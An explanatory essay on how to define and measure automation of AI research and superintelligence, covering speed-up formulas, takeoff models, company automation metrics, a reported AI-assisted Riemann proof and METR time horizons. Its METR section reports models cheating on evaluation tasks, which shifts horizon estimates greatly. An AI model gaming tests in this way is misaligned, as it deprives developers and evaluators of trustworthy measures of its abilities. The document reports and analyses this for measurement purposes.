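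An earlier version of the same milestone, from the group's scenario *AI 2027*, was much harder to reach. It required the equivalent of 30 times as many of the company's best researchers, each working 30 times as fast. A writer who says that a superhuman AI researcher has arrived, or will soon, may mean either version.

The next milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher, whose lead over the company's best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. The group measures these leads in standard deviations, which describe how far people typically differ from the average. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI has to be 6 above the best researcher, or 9 above the median. The definition is precise, but nobody could use it to certify a system. No laboratory has enough staff to show what 9 standard deviations looks like, so the definition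 refers to an imaginary population of researchers drawn from endless parallel Earths.

Planned Obsolescence applies the idea of removing people to whole sectors and distinguishes three stages. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can make at least some progress without people. Farming has never reached it, because tractors and combine harvesters, however much they add to the harvest, would stand idle without people. Parity comes when removing the machines would slow progress more than removing the people, which is what the definition of an automated coder requires for coding. Supremacy comes when removing people would speed up progress, as in chess, where a human partner can now only hinder a computer.

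The newsletter defines "full automation" of AI research as a point between parity and supremacy. At that point, if the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 percent. In the example above, AI would have to produce more than 75 units alone, so a system that produces 60 is past parity but short of full automation. The newsletter describes the 25 percent threshold as arbitrary, but most other definitions of full automation don't give a figure.

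Companies are unlikely to run this experiment because they would have to take their best people off the work to find out how much they needed them. Nor would a company hand its research to machines that could only just keep it going. According to the newsletter, adequacy will therefore probably pass unnoticed.

### The pace of research

Someone who worries about an intelligence explosion may care how fast research is going but not who does it. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* counts AI as accelerating research labour five times if it is as useful to the company as having its employees work five times faster. The company can spend no more on running the AI than it spends on salaries, a limit that definitions based on shares of the work lack.

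A high share of automated work doesn't guarantee a high speed. Let *p* be the share of research time that goes to tasks AI can take over, and *s* the number of times faster AI does them. If the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

A project that takes people 100 days shows how this works if AI does its part ten times as fast.

| Share automated (*p*) | Days of human work left | Days of AI work | Total days | Speed-up |
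|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 9.2 |

Automating a quarter of the work saves less than a quarter of the time, because AI still takes some time to do its part. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the overall speed-up. Thomas Kwa uses its limiting case, in which AI does its part in practically no time, in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The speed-up is then 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the automated share of the work, or 1.3, 10 and 100 for the three rows of the table.

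In this formula, *p* is the share of time that the tasks took *before* AI took them over. At *p* = 0.90, someone who visits the laboratory afterwards will see AI working for 9 of the 19 days and might report that less than half the work is automated. A visitor could just as easily overestimate the effect of automation. When AI makes analysis cheap, researchers may order far more of it, including charts that nobody would have paid a person to draw. AI could then be doing 90 percent of the laboratory's work while the project finishes hardly any sooner.

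The formula assumes that each step has to wait for the one before, but research teams often work on several things at once. Suppose 50 days of coding and 50 days of human discussion run at the same time. The project takes 50 days, and it still takes 50 if AI does the coding in 5, although the formula predicts that it will go 1.8 times as fast. If 90 days of coding run alongside 10 days of discussion, the same tenfold speed-up in coding cuts the project from 90 days to 10. That is nine times as fast, while the formula predicts 5.3. To apply the formula to a real laboratory, one would have to know which steps hold up the others.

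The pace of research also doesn't show whether AI can do it without people. In the bottom row of the table, research goes 9.2 times as fast, but the one remaining day of human work might be a decision that only a person can make. In that case, research would stop without people, so the laboratory wouldn't even have reached adequacy. Another laboratory, whose AI could do everything but very slowly and at great expense, would have reached adequacy without gaining any speed.

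### Does each gain make the next one easier?

Labour is only one ingredient of research, and running five times faster doesn't help an employee much if the chips are busy. So *A breakdown of AI capability levels* warns that accelerating research labour five times need not make progress five times as fast. Kwa's model includes both ingredients. It takes research output to be proportional to

*L*^α × *C*^ζ,

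where *L* is the amount of effective labour, *C* is the amount of computing power, and the two exponents describe how much more of each one helps. If α is 0.3, which is within the range Kwa considers plausible, ten times as much labour with the same computing power only doubles research output. For this reason AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress as a whole, can be much smaller than the acceleration of labour.

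Good's loop adds a second complication, because better AI makes research faster but each discovery may also make the next one harder to find. The model expresses this in one equation. If *S* is software efficiency (how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power) and *R* is research output, then

growth rate of *S* = *R* / *S*^β.

A higher β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. Suppose that β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient. Research output then has to double to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. If the better software triples research output, the feedback loop speeds up growth. If it raises output by only 50%, growth slows, even though AI is doing more of the research than before.

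Kwa thinks β is between 0.3 and 1. Even with the values in his ranges that most favour the loop, quadrupling software efficiency raises effective labour by a factor of up to 2.5 and research output by a factor of about 1.4, but research output would have to rise by a factor of 1.5 to keep up. The loop therefore never sustains itself in this model, and growing supplies of computing power have to make up the difference. Kwa deliberately built the model on cautious assumptions to find out how far AI could get under them. It leaves out the possibility that AI develops far better research taste than any person has.

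The AI Futures Project does model that possibility, and in its model, whether the loop takes off depends on taste. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, which matters most when experiments are scarce. The group compares how quickly AI's taste improves with how quickly ideas get harder to find, then works out whether each doubling of the research speed-up would take more or less time than the one before if only taste were improving. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the December 2025 model, each takes 1.2 times as long, using the middle estimate for each input. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take under three years at 0.7 and almost seven and a half at 1.2. The group is far from sure which is right, and doublings still got faster in 38 percent of its simulations.

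Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that empirical evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Neither they nor more skeptical researchers can point to a laboratory where AI does all the research, so both sides are extrapolating from periods when people did most of it.

Limited computing power can hold back the loop even if ideas remain easy to find. Once AI writes code almost instantly, writing it faster doesn't help, because there still has to be computing power available to run it. The AI Futures Project therefore finds that further automation of coding matters less and less. In its August 2026 update, the group also added a delay it had previously left out: a better training method doesn't improve the next AI until somebody uses it in a training run. This change lowered the group's estimate of how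 likely very fast takeoffs are. However, one of the group's authors points out that a project with an enormous supply of labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments.

### A break or a slope

Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* gives the argument for treating full automation as fundamentally different from partial automation, while conceding that this makes his own predictions more fragile. AI that automates 99 percent of research might still change the world far less than AI that automates all of it, because the last 1 percent would hold up everything else. For example, AI might design experiments that only people can run, or run them and then have to wait for a regulator's permission.

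The formula supports his view if AI is fast enough. If AI does its part 1,000 times as fast as people, research goes about 91 times as fast at *p* = 0.99 and 1,000 times as fast at *p* = 1. If AI is only ten times as fast, automating the last 1 percent raises the speed-up from 9.2 to 10, which is hardly a break. More importantly, full automation removes a limit on the speed-up. As long as people do 1 percent of the work at their usual speed, research can never go more than 100 times as fast, however good AI becomes.

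Kwa's model shows how AI could get ever closer to automating everything without crossing a clear threshold or ever finishing. Each gain in capability lets AI take over about the same fraction of the remaining work, so going from 90 to 99 percent takes about as much of an advance as going from 99 to 99.9. Each of these steps raises the ceiling on research output tenfold. Most of his simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output, partly because computing power grows. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, depending on how one defines it, because AI would already be speeding up research considerably.

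Something other than human work may also limit the pace of AI progress. In the conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra describes Arvind Narayanan's idea that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. The makers of a self-driving car or an agent that books travel have to learn from its failures in real conditions. This takes time, and people may not want to be the ones it fails on. The limit applies less to AI research, which happens mostly on computers but still has to wait for training runs and experiments. If waiting makes up 1 percent of the time, it limits the pace just as a step done by humans would, even when AI does all the research.

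So the pace of research probably changes gradually, unless AI can do without most of its experiments. There is a stronger case that independence changes abruptly, because after adequacy people could no longer stop AI research just by ceasing to work on it and would have to switch something off. This matters to anyone relying on staff to slow things down in an emergency. But adequacy might not be detectable from the pace of research at all, since the AI would still be much worse than the people it could replace.

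To turn one of these measures into a threshold, a company has to choose a value for it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how they use AI in research, but according to Bodkin and colleagues neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. The conditions for pausing or adding safeguards have so far mostly concerned the models themselves, such as their results on tests for dangerous capabilities. Bodkin and colleagues also describe a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Some doubted that anybody could define an effective red line for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion people are worried about. For example, a red line might be set at the point where AI does work that would take people 90 percent of their research time. A laboratory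 that crossed it might be doing research less than twice as fast as before if AI were only twice as fast as people at its part, or almost ten times as fast if AI were hundreds of times faster.

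## Defining AI that outperforms all humans combined

The explosion those researchers worry about would lead to superintelligence. People who use that word agree that it means AI far better than humans, but they disagree about which humans to compare it with. Some compare it with the best person at each task. Others compare it with a large organisation of experts, with all humans combined, or with humanity plus the tools and AI it already has.

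### Whom the machine has to beat

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and described three forms it could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. These descriptions don't specify how many people a machine must outperform to count as superintelligent.

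The least demanding comparison is between AI and individual people. According to Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, the commonly accepted definition of superintelligence is software that exceeds human cognitive capacities in every domain. The natural reading is that the software must beat the best surgeon at surgical decisions and the best tax lawyer at tax law, but doesn't have to outperform a whole hospital or law firm.

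The physicist Anthony Aguirre might not count a machine that only just met this definition as superintelligence. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, uses "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He writes that no single human has this kind of intelligence, but a large group of top experts would have it if combined. He reserves "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass human abilities and outperform collective human expertise. His description of full AGI covers the range of the experts' knowledge but not necessarily the amount of work they do, since a hospital's specialists can see hundreds of patients at once. Aguirre addresses this by imagining a system that handles the diagnoses, clinical trials and staff schedules of several hospitals simultaneously. His AGI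 is therefore close to what others would call a collective superintelligence.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It must also finish in about a tenth of the time or less. A group of that size is comparable to a large corporation or a whole specialised research field. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise people could in theory match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. The comparison also assumes that people organise themselves as well as possible, so if one brilliant person would do better alone than any team, the machine has to beat that person.

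Genewein and colleagues deliberately leave the boundary between AGI and superintelligence rough because they think of intelligence as a continuum. They base this on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of how well a system does across every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−*K*) × *V*.

Here *V* is how well the system does at a task and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, so a task with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every task. Genewein and colleagues don't use the score literally, and it has no threshold that a certifier could use to decide where superintelligence begins.

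In March 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. Fletcher and Khan find that some discussions of AGI also imply a comparison with all of humanity. Whether an AI meets this standard depends on how the humans' abilities are combined. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. A team that included Kasparov and let him choose every move would have been as strong as he was. So a machine may beat humanity when people decide by majority vote and still lose when they defer to their best player.

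The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories ask for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. "All humans" could mean each human separately or all of them together, and the ban would cover much less capable systems under the first reading.

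A definition that compares AI with humanity and its tools can require at most a tie if those tools include the AI itself, because humanity can always do at least as well as the AI by letting it work alone. Genewein and colleagues consider one such definition, which they call "human obsolescence": a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. They prefer their own definition, partly because this one could set a much higher bar if people keep finding ways to add something to ever better AI. They also think it could lead people to conclude wrongly that humans no longer matter, when humans would still be needed to get results that humans find worthwhile. But this kind of comparison with humanity and its tools is right for someone who fears that AI could overpower humanity, since people would defend themselves with every computer and loyal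 AI system they had.

Some companies use the word "superintelligence" for products that needn't meet any of these standards. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them achieve their goals and be a better friend, and said that devices such as smart glasses would become people's main computers. The publication Transformer doubts that he understands or believes in superintelligence as others define it. Zuckerberg contrasted his plan with using superintelligence to automate all valuable work, but the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler replied that business owners would use a personal superintelligence to automate other people's work if they could.

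Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wants a "humanist superintelligence" that serves people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in particular fields, such as medicine. Genewein and colleagues don't count AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as superintelligent, and they wouldn't count a system that was superhuman only at diagnosis either. Microsoft could therefore truthfully announce superintelligence under its own definition years before anyone met DeepMind's.

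### A million copies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known picture of a collective superintelligence in a 2024 essay, where he described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His geniuses are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, but a collective definition doesn't require that. Suppose that a company runs a million copies of a system that is only as good as a trained researcher, and that each copy works ten times as fast as a person. Together they supply

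1,000,000 × 10 = 10,000,000

researchers' worth of work. UNESCO's 2021 science report put the number of researchers in the world at about 8.9 million in 2018, counted as full-time posts. The copies would supply more research labour than all of them, although no copy would be smarter than the best human researcher, or even as smart. (This assumes that the copies keep office hours. If they worked day and night, they would supply about four times as much.)

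The copies would also do far more work than the group in DeepMind's definition. A group of 20,000 experts would do 200,000 years of work in a decade, while the copies would do ten million years of work in one year.

If superintelligence is defined by the amount of work an AI can do, a company could meet the definition without improving its model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. If costs keep falling fourfold a year, a workload that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The same model could fall short of superintelligence this year and qualify later because its owner can afford to run more copies. Such a definition has to state how many copies may run and how much computing power they may use, or nobody can tell whether a given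 model meets it.

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed wrongly treats the two as interchangeable. Some problems require one person to think for ten years, with each idea building on the one before. A copy that works ten times as fast solves such a problem in a year, while ten million people at ordinary speed still need ten years. Other problems may require an idea that no researcher at this level would ever have, however many copies there are and however fast they run. Only Bostrom's quality superintelligence would help with those.

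The sum also leaves out coordination. People in large organisations spend much of their time on meetings and reports, and AI could avoid some of this. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, and that copies can share what they learn directly instead of putting it into words. A company could train one copy to specialise in enzymes, duplicate it as needed, and switch off the duplicates when they finish. But copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. If one overlooks a flaw in an argument, asking the others to check it may not help much.

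Ten million AI copies working as researchers would roughly double the world's research labour, but they would not double the number of laboratories available for experiments. Kwa's formula for AI research can be applied loosely to science as a whole by substituting laboratories for computing power. If α is 0.3, doubling the labour with the same laboratories multiplies output by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23 percent. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody has measured α for all of science and the copies might find ways to get more out of each experiment. Still, it shows that AI could supply more research labour than humanity does without doubling the rate of discovery.

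Physical limits would slow even a much smarter system. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly the system analyses the results. Amodei acknowledges such limits in his essay, and Genewein and colleagues warn that superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent and might not cure ageing or restore the climate. Whether the million copies count as superintelligence therefore depends on what they are compared with and what the comparison measures.

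| The system has to beat | Do the million copies qualify? |
|---|---|
| The best person at each task | On speed, often; on quality, no, because the best researchers are still better |
| A large organisation of experts | On problems that many workers can divide among themselves, yes |
| All humans combined | In research labour, yes; in labour of every kind, no, because the world has billions of workers |
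| Humanity with its tools and AI | No, as long as people and copies together achieve more than the copies alone |

### Grading work that nobody can follow

A direct comparison would require hiring 20,000 experts for ten years and limiting them to the technology of 2010, which nobody is likely to do. A cheaper test would be to train a model only on material from before 2011, give it a problem that was open at the time, and see whether it gets further in a year than the whole field did by 2020. The model's results could be checked against what people have since discovered, but somebody would have to judge whether any results beyond that were right.

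Mathematicians faced this difficulty before AI was involved. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture is that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After four years of review, a panel of twelve referees was only "99 percent sure" that the proof was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which took until 2014.

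The same approach took a day with a far longer proof in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a particular function equals zero. If it is true, prime numbers never stray too far from their expected distribution. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical arguments. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks the argument for gaps using basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

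On 21 November, both the non-profit that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which uses Lean to formalise mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians used several independent checkers, two of which have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The mathematicians also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code.

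Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that the proof checker Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so a person has to check that this statement matches the real problem. That was fairly easy here because, according to Xataka, Alpöge used a one-line definition of the hypothesis that someone else had already written for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics.

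By December, however, no journal had published a complete account that people could read. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era". They require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt considers the proof extremely likely to be correct but says no human understands it yet. That may change, since one team says it has compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof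 may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), which would make it more than 200 times shorter.

So the Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly true, and a mathematician working with an AI has done something that generations of mathematicians tried and failed to do. The checks don't show how much of this was Claude's work, because Lean can check a proof but not how it was found. The account of how it was found comes from Alpöge, whose employer went public the same week. He gives Claude a great deal of credit, saying it "far outpaced" him near the end, but also says that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem. An earlier attempt by Claude hadn't settled the hypothesis, though Anthropic reports that it produced a new partial result. Testing whether Claude meets the human obsolescence definition even in this one field would require giving it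 comparable problems with and without a mathematician like Alpöge.

It is also unclear whether the proof was beyond the best human. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft of a rival proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. According to Datta, Masullo calls the paper incomplete and released it with gaps in the logic. If he or others can fill them, one person will have matched the achievement alone, though probably more slowly, since Alpöge and Claude reportedly needed about six weeks. If the gaps can't be filled, the case that AI has overtaken the best mathematicians is stronger.

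In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates thinks the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a famous move that AlphaGo made in 2016 against one of the world's best Go players. But AlphaGo could only play Go, and Genewein and colleagues give it as an example of a system that is not superintelligent. Even if AI is now better at mathematics than every mathematician, it must also be better than every expert in other fields to meet any of the four comparisons.

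### From one proof to every field

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks models will greatly surpass people in every field. In an argument quoted in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he calls the Riemann hypothesis possibly the most intellectually demanding problem humanity has ever devised. He says AI research is much less demanding, so models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of it and to be superhuman at improving themselves. The remaining gaps, he says, are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reports that Musk announced on 22 November that "unequivocal" superintelligence was already here.

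A precedent supports Wang's view. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Wang concluded then that models were held back more by missing knowledge, context and practical skills than by a lack of intelligence, and over the next two years they became much better at coding and cybersecurity. Sceptical forecasts have also done badly. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, had put the chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of the year at 10 percent.

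These mistakes are evidence that AI is improving faster than experts expect, at least in mathematics. Wang's conclusion also depends on difficulty being a single scale, so that a machine that can solve the hardest problem can solve all the easier ones. People's abilities don't follow such a scale, and AI's are even more uneven. *Understanding AI* suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. If so, models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

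Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a model's flawed arguments do little harm, even by the thousand, if Lean rejects them all and accepts the one that works. AI research shares some of this advantage. A researcher can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate, though this may take weeks and a lot of computing power. Wang's inference is therefore more convincing for AI research than for biology or economics, which he also expects AI to accelerate massively. Even in AI research, "experimentation" is a large gap to leave open, because it is one of the main things that would hold back the million copies. A proof that needed no experiments can't show how quickly AI will overcome that limit.

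Superintelligence is hard to recognise, as well as hard to build, in fields that lack a checker. Anyone can see who won a game of Go or whether a new battery lasts longer, even without understanding how it was done. A finance ministry couldn't judge a fifty-year pension plan from a supposedly superintelligent AI economist so easily, because it couldn't define a good pension system in one line of code and the results would come too late for it to choose another plan. It could check the plan's forecasts for the next year or two, and it could ask a second AI to look for flaws. But the second AI would have to be nearly as good as the first without sharing its blind spots, and the ministry would need a way to tell which was right when they disagreed.

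## Measuring how much AI research is automated

The automation of AI research should be relatively easy to measure, because the work happens on computers that can record every line of code and every experiment. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from such records, and a few outsiders have run their own checks. Each figure relates to the share of the work AI does, how independently of people it works, or the pace of research, but rarely to all three.

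### Code and tasks

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because line counts don't measure quality.

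The count also includes work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. If Anthropic would never have had an engineer spend four years on them, Claude's work was useful but didn't save four years of research time.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses the company's own models to rate research tasks on Epoch AI's scale, instead of counting lines of code. It put the share of work that Claude "leads" at 26 percent in August 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the share was under 1 percent in February and that Claude doesn't yet work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents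 and calls it a prototype.

Both the records and the rater could distort the result. A researcher who tells colleagues on Slack that Claude ran an experiment may not mention the hour spent correcting it. Even a small bias would matter, because more than 90 percent of the work is rated "collaborates" or above, and about two thirds is exactly one grade below "leads". A slightly better model or a slightly more generous rater could move much of that work up. Anthropic could check whether the rater is too generous by having people rate a random sample of the same work.

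Paraphrasing can also change the figure's meaning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the 26 percent as work "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision". On Epoch AI's scale, when AI "leads" a task, the supervisor also corrects the AI's course and approves the results. Someone who read only the paraphrase could think that a quarter of Anthropic's research already runs by itself.

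### How much help the agents need

OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern is about independence, but its definition allows for human direction, so a system still qualifies if someone has to correct it halfway through a task. OpenAI could therefore announce the milestone in the same post that reported human intervention in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The definition also includes tasks that take a few days. These probably need more help than tasks that fit into one working day, since OpenAI finds that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

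An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain, which can greatly change the success rate. If agents clearly succeed at 50 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 20, and the other 30 are uncertain, the published success rate would be 71 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent. The count of interventions is also crude, because a one-word correction adds as much to it as a complete change of plan.

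OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures running time. An agent that runs for eight hours may do what a person does in one hour or in two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the figure shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Spending is similarly ambiguous. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which could reflect either great productivity or many failed attempts.

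OpenAI says that people still make the important decisions in its research. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that its agents produce, but this is weak evidence for the claim, because planning would make up a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. A decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while the code for the project may run to thousands of lines.

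Anthropic measures success by asking a Claude model whether Claude clearly completed a task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic and OpenAI use different tasks, judges and definitions of success, so their results don't show whose agents are more independent.

### Answering a question and choosing one

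Most of the impressive results come from tests in which people set the goal. Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Another Anthropic experiment gave agents more freedom to study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score runs from 0 percent, if the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, to 100 percent, if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. Claude agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had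 chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a session with Claude, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model won 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic points out that the comparison favours the models, since it picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. The improvement between models is more informative than the win rate, though with 129 cases chance could shift each figure by about 8 percentage points.

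Outside evaluations have been less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers and had the original authors judge the results. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both of their attempts. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. This is a better test of research than measuring a speed-up, because someone who knows the problem well judges the answer. But the sample is very small. Even if authors accepted half of all such attempts, they would reject both of the first two a quarter of the time. The agents also didn't have to find a question worth asking.

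Chan and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI did have to choose its own research question. An automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops generally accept more preliminary work than the conferences that host them, so this shows that AI can choose a publishable question, but not that it can choose one that would improve the next model. Chan and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though the tasks take them hours or days.

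### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known outside measure of how long a task AI can handle. Understanding AI describes how METR hired programmers and timed them on the same tasks it gives to models. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies on past data, takes people about eight hours. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people need. The curve looks roughly like this:

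chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *k* is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a one in two chance of success. If *k* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes a 3-hour task 80 percent of the time and a 48-hour task 20 percent of the time. So an employer can't count on a model with a 12-hour horizon to finish 12 hours of work.

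Time horizons have grown from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Longer horizons are harder to measure because METR needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail at, and it has to pay skilled people to do those tasks. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

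Cheating makes the horizon even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 40 hours, solves four without cheating, cheats on three and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40 percent, and the horizon is probably below 40 hours. If the tester discards the three cheating attempts, the rate is four out of seven, or 57 percent, and if cheating counts as success, it is 70 percent. In both of these cases, the horizon is probably above 40 hours. When a suite has few long tasks, the scoring of a few attempts can change the horizon a lot.

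Counting cheating as failure seems right for an employer, who needs the work done. A safety team might prefer the higher figures, because a model that finds an unexpected way to pass a long test has shown considerable ability, even if it isn't the kind its developers wanted.

### How much faster research goes

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the real figure was somewhat lower. Even an accurate figure would measure employees' output rather than the progress of AI, which also depends on computing power.

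Researchers disagree about how much a gain in employees' productivity speeds up overall progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity uplift it observed, or about a fortyfold gain. Redwood guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough. In the formula Kwa uses, where output grows with a power of labour, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19 and Redwood's implies about 0.43. A fourfold gain in labour would then speed up progress 1.3 times on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times on Redwood's.

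Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI makes its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 5.5, which launched in September, Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

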